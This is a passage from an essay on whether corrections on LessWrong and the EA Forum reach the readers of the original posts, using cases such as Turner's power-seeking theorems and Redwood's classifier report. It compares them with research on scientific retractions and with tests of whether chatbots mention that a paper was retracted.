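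Three readers reacted differently, and all reasonably. One responded, "I just fell in love with SI." Another concluded that if the institute had ignored standard advice about running a charity, it might also have ignored the basics in its disagreements with mainstream AI researchers. A third thought that critics might hear Muehlhauser as boasting about not being completely incompetent.

Karnofsky received lavish praise for the critique. One reader was "blown away" by how rational and unconfrontational it was, and thought the institute desperately needed to hire someone like him, even though he had just advised people not to fund it. Regular users of LessWrong evidently value a careful, courteous argument even when they dislike its conclusion. Warm comments under a correction may therefore reflect its manner, so an author can't use them to judge how many readers now agree.

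### Studies of scientists who admit error

Researchers have studied the same question in science, where the consequences are easier to measure. They have looked at how often scientists admit mistakes, how colleagues say they would react, and what happens to citations afterwards.

*Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer et al., 2021) reported on the Loss-of-Confidence Project, which invited psychologists to explain publicly why they no longer believed the main result of one of their own papers. Contributors had to have lost confidence mainly because of a problem with the study's theory or methods for which they accepted responsibility. The project produced only 13 statements. The team then anonymously surveyed 316 researchers from various fields, and 44% said they had lost confidence in at least one of their published findings. Only about 17% of that group said this had become public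 in any way.

The respondents chose to take part, so 44% may be too high for scientists in general. The gap between private doubt and public correction is more informative, and it probably exists on forums too. Some researchers kept quiet because they weren't sure how to go public, or because they thought the paper had attracted too little attention for it to matter. Uncertainty about how to go public should be rarer on LessWrong, where an author can add a notice in a few minutes. Lack of attention may be just as common a reason there, because most posts get little. Other researchers worried about their co-authors' feelings or their own reputations, and forum authors can have the same worries.

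This also limits what the LessWrong examples can show. Authors who corrected themselves there may have had the least to lose, or may have expected a sympathetic audience. If so, the friendly comments they received would not reliably indicate how readers would treat an author who is still deciding whether to publish a correction.

In *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015) asked 281 published scientists to imagine that other researchers had failed to replicate a finding. Some participants imagined that the finding was their own, and others that it was someone else's. The scenarios also varied in whether the original researcher admitted to having probably been wrong. Participants who imagined that the finding was their own expected more damage to their reputation than those judging someone else would have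 inflicted. Admitting error harmed the researcher's reputation less than refusing to.

The study compared admitting a mistake with not admitting it, in both cases after other people had found evidence of one. Turner's 2019 clarification fits this well, since Kosoy and Shah had shown him the error and other readers could have found it too. The result applies less to an author who is the first to notice a problem and could stay silent without anyone knowing. The judgements were also about an imaginary colleague, whereas real readers may have relied on the work or may dislike the author for other reasons.

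*The Retraction Penalty* (Lu and colleagues, 2013) measured citations rather than opinions. It compared papers that authors had published before a retraction with similar papers by authors who had no retractions. After the retraction, the earlier papers received on average 6.9% fewer citations per year. This loss disappeared when the authors had reported the error themselves.

This is encouraging because it measures what scientists did over several years, whereas the experiment measured what they said about a scenario. However, journals often retract papers because of fraud or other misconduct, and people who commit fraud seldom report it. Some of the difference between self-reported retractions and others is therefore probably due to readers treating honest mistakes differently from dishonesty, rather than to the act of confessing. An author who hid an honest mistake might lose less than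 the average for retractions that authors did not report.

Lu and colleagues' result is also the hardest to apply to a forum. A journal retraction formally withdraws a paper, usually for a serious flaw in its data or analysis. Turner and Carlsmith revised judgements about what an argument implies or how likely a catastrophe is, and careful people can disagree about those. Readers should find such changes easier to forgive, but may find it harder to tell whether the new view is better.

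A LessWrong author who publishes a correction as a new post keeps the original's karma and can earn more, whereas a scientist who retracts a paper loses a publication. Turner's original and clarification have 204 points between them, and Redwood's two reports have 285. Karma therefore gives authors little reason to avoid correcting themselves. Someone whose job or funding depends on people who don't vote on the forum could still have more to lose.

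## Whether corrections reached the readers of the originals

A correction can get as many votes as the original post and still miss most of its readers. Redwood's follow-up outscored its first report by one point, but different people may have voted on each. Turner's warning is at the top of a page that many people read years before he added it, and others know the same work from a podcast or a printed book. Finding out how many of these readers know about the warning would require records of who read what and when, and the forums publish almost none.

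### What the forums know about their readers

LessWrong doesn't display page views, but *LessWrong analytics (February 2009 to January 2017)* gives Google Analytics figures for the site's 20 most viewed posts in that period. Karnofsky's 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute isn't among them, so it had at most about 95,000 views, the figure for the post in 20th place. The data end four months after Karnofsky published his reversal, so nearly all of the critique's recorded views came before it.

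The same list shows that votes can be a poor measure of readership. The most viewed post, *Don't Get Offended*, had 681,000 views and 32 upvotes. A commenter noticed that it ranked highly on Google for the words in its title, so many visitors probably came from search and had no account to vote with. Another post had 107,000 views and 4 upvotes. Page views can mislead too. If repeat views within a visit count only once, *Don't Get Offended* drops to 128,000 views and seventh place.

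According to *PR FAQ sharing readership data with Forum authors*, an average EA Forum post gets about 500 views but only about 15 votes. The top 5% of posts accounted for about half of all views and reading time, according to a finding from *Analyzing view metrics on the EA Forum* quoted by a commenter on that post. Since people mostly write corrections to posts that became famous, a correction published separately would also have to be among the most-read posts to reach a similar number of people.

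The EA Forum now shows authors a daily graph of views for each of their posts, so an author who adds a correction notice can see how many visits the page has had since then. LessWrong users have argued about whether their site should offer something similar. In the discussion under *Data analysis of LW*, one user pointed out that ten upvotes mean something very different on a post with 15 views than on one with 100. Another feared that view counts would gradually push even experienced writers towards clickbait, and a third thought this would not happen if only the author could see the number. Private counts would be particularly useful for deciding where to publish a correction. An author has good reason to put a notice on an old post if it still gets a hundred visits a week, but would do better to write something new if it gets none.

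Even daily view counts would not show whether a correction reached the original readers, because the later visits could all come from new ones. LessWrong probably has the data to find out. Its recommendation engine is meant to leave out posts that a user has already read, so the site must keep some record of what logged-in users open. The team could count how many logged-in users who read Turner's post before May 2023 have since reopened it or opened the memo in which he dismissed his theorems.

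Without such a count, the evidence has to come from traces that readers and publishers leave in public. Each has its own gaps.

| Trace | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Pingbacks | Which posts and comments on the same site link to a post | Papers, podcasts, and anyone who read without linking |
| Citations | Which researchers used a work, and which copy they cited | Whether they knew about a correction and left it out |
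| Course lists | What teachers assign | What former students read before the list changed |
| Printed books | The exact text that owners have | Whether they have visited the web page since |
| Recordings | Which account of the work listeners heard | Whether they ever looked at the written version |

### Two copies of the same paper

Turner and colleagues have posted ten versions of their first power-seeking paper on the preprint server arXiv. The tenth, posted on 28 January 2023, almost 14 months after the ninth, contains the footnote about reward. arXiv shows this version by default. The conference's copy, published in 2021, does not have the footnote, and its page still had the original abstract in August 2026. Researchers usually prefer to cite the conference version because it has passed peer review.

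In his two papers on power-seeking, Thorstad cites the conference version and doesn't mention the footnote, the notice or the memo. He published the first in November 2024, 18 months after Turner's notice, and the second in June 2026, more than three years after it. Two papers by one author are a tiny sample, but he examines the 2021 model at much greater length than a typical citing paper would.

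Two papers that both omit Turner's disclaimers are weak evidence about citing papers in general. If half of all citing papers mentioned the disclaimers, two chosen at random would both omit them a quarter of the time, and two by the same author would probably do so more often.

Thorstad's reference lists are more informative because they include other work that its authors later corrected, such as Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecasts, which she revised two years later.

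| Work | What Thorstad cites | Would someone following the reference see the correction? |
|---|---|---|
| Turner's first paper | The 2021 conference version | No |
| Turner and Tadepalli's sequel | The 2022 conference version | They would see its caveats about reward, but not Turner's later dismissal of it |
| Carlsmith's report | The report, dated 2021, with a link to arXiv | Yes, in the abstract |
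| Cotra's forecasts | Her 2020 announcement on the Alignment Forum | Not from the reference, which is to the older post |

Carlsmith's correction reaches readers of the original best. Thorstad gives the report's original date, but his link leads to the version with the higher, revised estimate in its abstract. He also cites the shorter version that Carlsmith wrote for an Oxford University Press collection, which includes the revised estimate too, so a reader who follows either reference will find it.

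Thorstad cites Cotra's post on the Alignment Forum, so he can't have left out Turner's notice merely because it appeared on a forum. He may not have seen it, or he may have considered it irrelevant, since a philosopher can assess a published argument without asking whether its author still believes it. The first paper also has five authors, and the notice and memo express only Turner's view.

Still, the omission can mislead an outsider. Thorstad works out replies that Turner and his colleagues might make to his objections, and then answers them, so someone who learned about the theorems from Thorstad's papers would probably think Turner still defends them. But Turner had already rejected the style of counting argument that Thorstad was attacking, and mentioning this would have helped Thorstad's case.

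Thorstad did get some of the substance of Turner's correction from another source. In his 2024 paper, he warns against confusing what training rewards with what a model learns to pursue, citing a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. That warning is close to Turner's main reason for disowning his post. But Thorstad dropped the passage from his 2026 paper, where he raises three objections to the model instead of five. There he illustrates the theorems by describing an agent that "values" eight states at 3, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1 and 1, and then shuffling the numbers. In Turner's model those numbers are rewards. By treating them as the agent's values, Thorstad adopts, for the sake of argument, the assumption Turner came to regret. He adds, though, that the model leaves out how an agent acquires its values.

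The quotations in Thorstad's 2024 paper suggest that an author should put a caveat in the main text of the paper it qualifies. Thorstad quotes at length from the passage in which Turner and Tadepalli describe the step from their theorem to real agents as speculation, and he uses it against them. That passage is in the main text of the conference version, where anyone who reads the paper closely enough to criticise it will find it. Readers have to go looking for a caveat posted on a forum.

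Citation counts would not show any of this, because a 40-page critique and a passing mention each count as one citation. The counts also include mistaken citations. In the 2026 paper, Thorstad lists "Turner and Schneider 2020" among the theorems that build on the 2021 model. His bibliography shows that this is a handbook chapter about merging with AI and enhancing the brain, and that its first author is Cody Turner, not Alex Turner.

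### Links and comments on the forum

Readers on LessWrong had a better chance of hearing about the warning. Turner edited *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* and also pasted the warning's full text into a comment below it, which, unlike an edit, could reach people who had subscribed to the discussion. He also wrote that he was going to add the warning to other relevant posts in the series.

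At least some people who discuss the theorems there know about Turner's doubts. In one exchange about an article explaining the theorems, a commenter referred to remarks by Turner that the article's author had already taken into account. The commenter argued that the theorems show what happens when someone selects from a whole collection of possible agents in a particular way, not that an individual agent will probably seek power. The two agreed on most of this, and the commenter offered to add a short caveat to the article. A correction can spread this way to explanations that the original author didn't write, but only if a well-informed reader happens to come across them.

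A raw count of pingbacks is an unreliable way to compare originals with corrections, because it includes both people who link to a post because they rely on it and people who link to it to reject it. The layout of the correction also matters. The fire alarm post now has its retraction at the top of the page, so readers who follow a link to the post will see it even if the person who linked there hadn't heard about the retraction. Redwood's two reports are on separate pages, so readers who follow a link to the first see only the short notice about its tone and have to click again to learn what went wrong.

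A post's pingbacks don't include links from outside the site. arXiv keeps a separate list for papers and shows three blog links to Turner's first paper. That is few for work discussed so much on the forums, and the count probably reflects how arXiv collects links more than how many exist.

### A book, two podcasts and a course

In late 2021, LessWrong's team published the best posts from its review of 2019 as a set of printed books, *The Engines of Cognition*. The set includes Turner's power-seeking post. He had rewritten the post for that review a year earlier, so the printed text is presumably the rewritten version, without the false general claim. Readers of the books would therefore have seen his first correction but not his second, a warning he added about 17 months after the books came out.

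Including a post in a book also endorses it in a way that is hard to withdraw. Someone who opens the book in 2026 finds the power-seeking post alongside Christiano's *What failure looks like* among the best writing of its year, with no indication that the power-seeking post's author now considers it practically irrelevant to alignment. A later printing could include a note, but that would not change the copies people already have.

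Podcast listeners are also unusually hard to reach with a correction. Filan (2021) interviewed Turner in September of that year about the first paper and an earlier one on AI systems that avoid unnecessary side effects. Turner was still a graduate student and had not yet begun to doubt that the theorems applied to real AI. The Technical AI Safety Podcast also ran an interview (*TASP Ep 3*). Its host wanted to make papers "more parsable" and found the first paper tricky but very rewarding. Both shows were useful because the paper is difficult, but people who rely on a spoken explanation are less likely to reread the paper and notice a new footnote.

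A host can still add a note to an episode's description or transcript. Filan's show publishes transcripts, so a note there would at least reach people who find the interview through search. Turner's memo is also available as audio in LessWrong's podcast of popular posts, but people who subscribe only to the other shows won't receive it.

Redwood's correction fared better. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, includes *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* in its recordings of course readings. The recording's description gives the project's original aim and Redwood's admission that the project fell well short of it. Reading only the description gives a more accurate idea of the project than reading only the original report.

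It's unclear from the recording's page whether the course has also used the original report. Students can mostly do without it, because the follow-up explains the project's aim as well as its results. BlueDot probably chose the follow-up because it works as a standalone lesson. A course has little use for a one-line notice, or for a technical clarification like Turner's from December 2019, which makes sense only to people who know the theorem it corrects.

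But most students who take BlueDot's course were never misled by the first report, so the course mainly brings the correction to newcomers. Teaching the follow-up there doesn't make people who read the original in May 2022 and then stopped following the project any more likely to hear about the correction.

### What happens to retracted papers

Formal retractions in science are publicized much more widely than edits to forum posts. A journal marks the paper as retracted, databases repeat the notice, and some reference managers warn users who have saved a copy. If even these retractions often go unnoticed, a forum author can't expect an edit alone to be noticed more often.

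In *Continued use of retracted papers*, Hsiao and Schneider (2021) studied 7,813 retracted papers listed in PubMed, the main database of biomedical research. They collected 169,434 citations to these papers and extracted the surrounding passages where the full text was openly available. Of 13,252 passages written after the retraction, only 722, or 5.4%, acknowledged it. Researchers cited the papers in much the same way after retraction as before.

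Hsiao and Schneider's figure covers biomedicine and doesn't show why the other authors didn't mention the retraction. Some may have finished their own paper before it happened, or copied the reference from an older manuscript. Thorstad had far longer than a typical publication delay to learn about Turner's notice. But the biomedical authors were often relying on findings that a journal had withdrawn, which is a more serious failure than criticising theorems that are still correct.

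If Turner's disclaimers were acknowledged as often as these retractions, two independently chosen citations would both omit them about 89% of the time. We should therefore expect Thorstad to omit them even without any special barrier between forums and academic philosophy.

*Dynamics of cross-platform attention to retracted papers* (Peng et al., 2022) tracked mentions of 3,851 retracted papers on social media, in the news, on blogs and in reference works such as Wikipedia. It compared them with unretracted papers from the same journals with similar publication years, numbers of authors and author reputations. The retracted papers got more attention after publication than the others, even from news outlets and other edited sources. By the time of the retraction, interest in the findings had already run out, so people were mostly discussing the retraction itself.

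LessWrong posts get most of their exposure within days, so a late correction is likely to miss much of the original audience. Turner published his first clarification 15 days after the power-seeking post, when many of its readers were probably still following the discussion, but his notice came more than three years later. The retraction of the fire alarm post had a better chance of reaching the original readers because people were still arguing in the comments when it appeared.

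Peng and colleagues also found that tweets about the retracted papers tended to be more critical than tweets about the others, so some readers had evidently noticed problems before the journals acted. Readers also noticed problems early in several of the forum cases. Ngo's objection appeared in the comments under Turner's post years before Turner accepted it, and comments under Redwood's first report already questioned whether the project had worked. Readers who already knew about these problems were the most likely to see the corrections, though they needed them least.

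### Whether chatbots pass corrections on

Many people now ask a chatbot about a paper instead of opening it, but in tests from 2025, chatbots usually failed to mention that retracted papers had been retracted. In principle, a chatbot with access to both an original and its correction could solve much of the problem by mentioning them together, even to someone who has never heard of the correction.

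Thelwall and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, chose 217 papers that had received a lot of online attention and had been retracted or had other serious problems. They asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to assess the quality of each one 30 times. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 190 of the papers got fairly high marks. They then asked the model ten times whether each of 61 claims from the retracted papers was true. About two-thirds of the answers were yes, or at least favourable.

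A search engine should help, since the model doesn't have to remember the retraction. *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (MIT Technology Review, 2025) describes a study in which researchers asked GPT-4o questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Its answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in three. The magazine's reporters then put questions based on the same 21 papers to four AI tools for finding and summarising research:

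| Tool | Retracted papers it cited, out of 21 | Answers that noted the retraction |
|---|---|---|
| Elicit | 5 | 0 |
| Perplexity | 11 | 0 |
| Ai2 ScholarQA | 17 | 0 |
| Consensus | 18 | 0 |

The company behind Consensus then added retraction data from publishers and other sources. When the reporters repeated the test about two months later, Consensus cited five of the papers instead of 18. The models in all these tests were much weaker than current ones, so the failure rates are probably out of date. The improvement in Consensus is more likely to remain relevant, because it came from better information, not a more capable model.

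Forum corrections don't appear in databases of retracted papers, so this fix would not help with them. A tool that opens Turner's post will find the warning in its first lines, and one that opens Carlsmith's abstract will find his new estimate. But a tool that retrieves the conference version of Turner's paper will get the theorems without the footnote, just as a human reader would. For Karnofsky's 2012 critique, it would have to find his later essay on another site and connect the two. A capable model with a search engine could do that if it checked whether Karnofsky had changed his mind.
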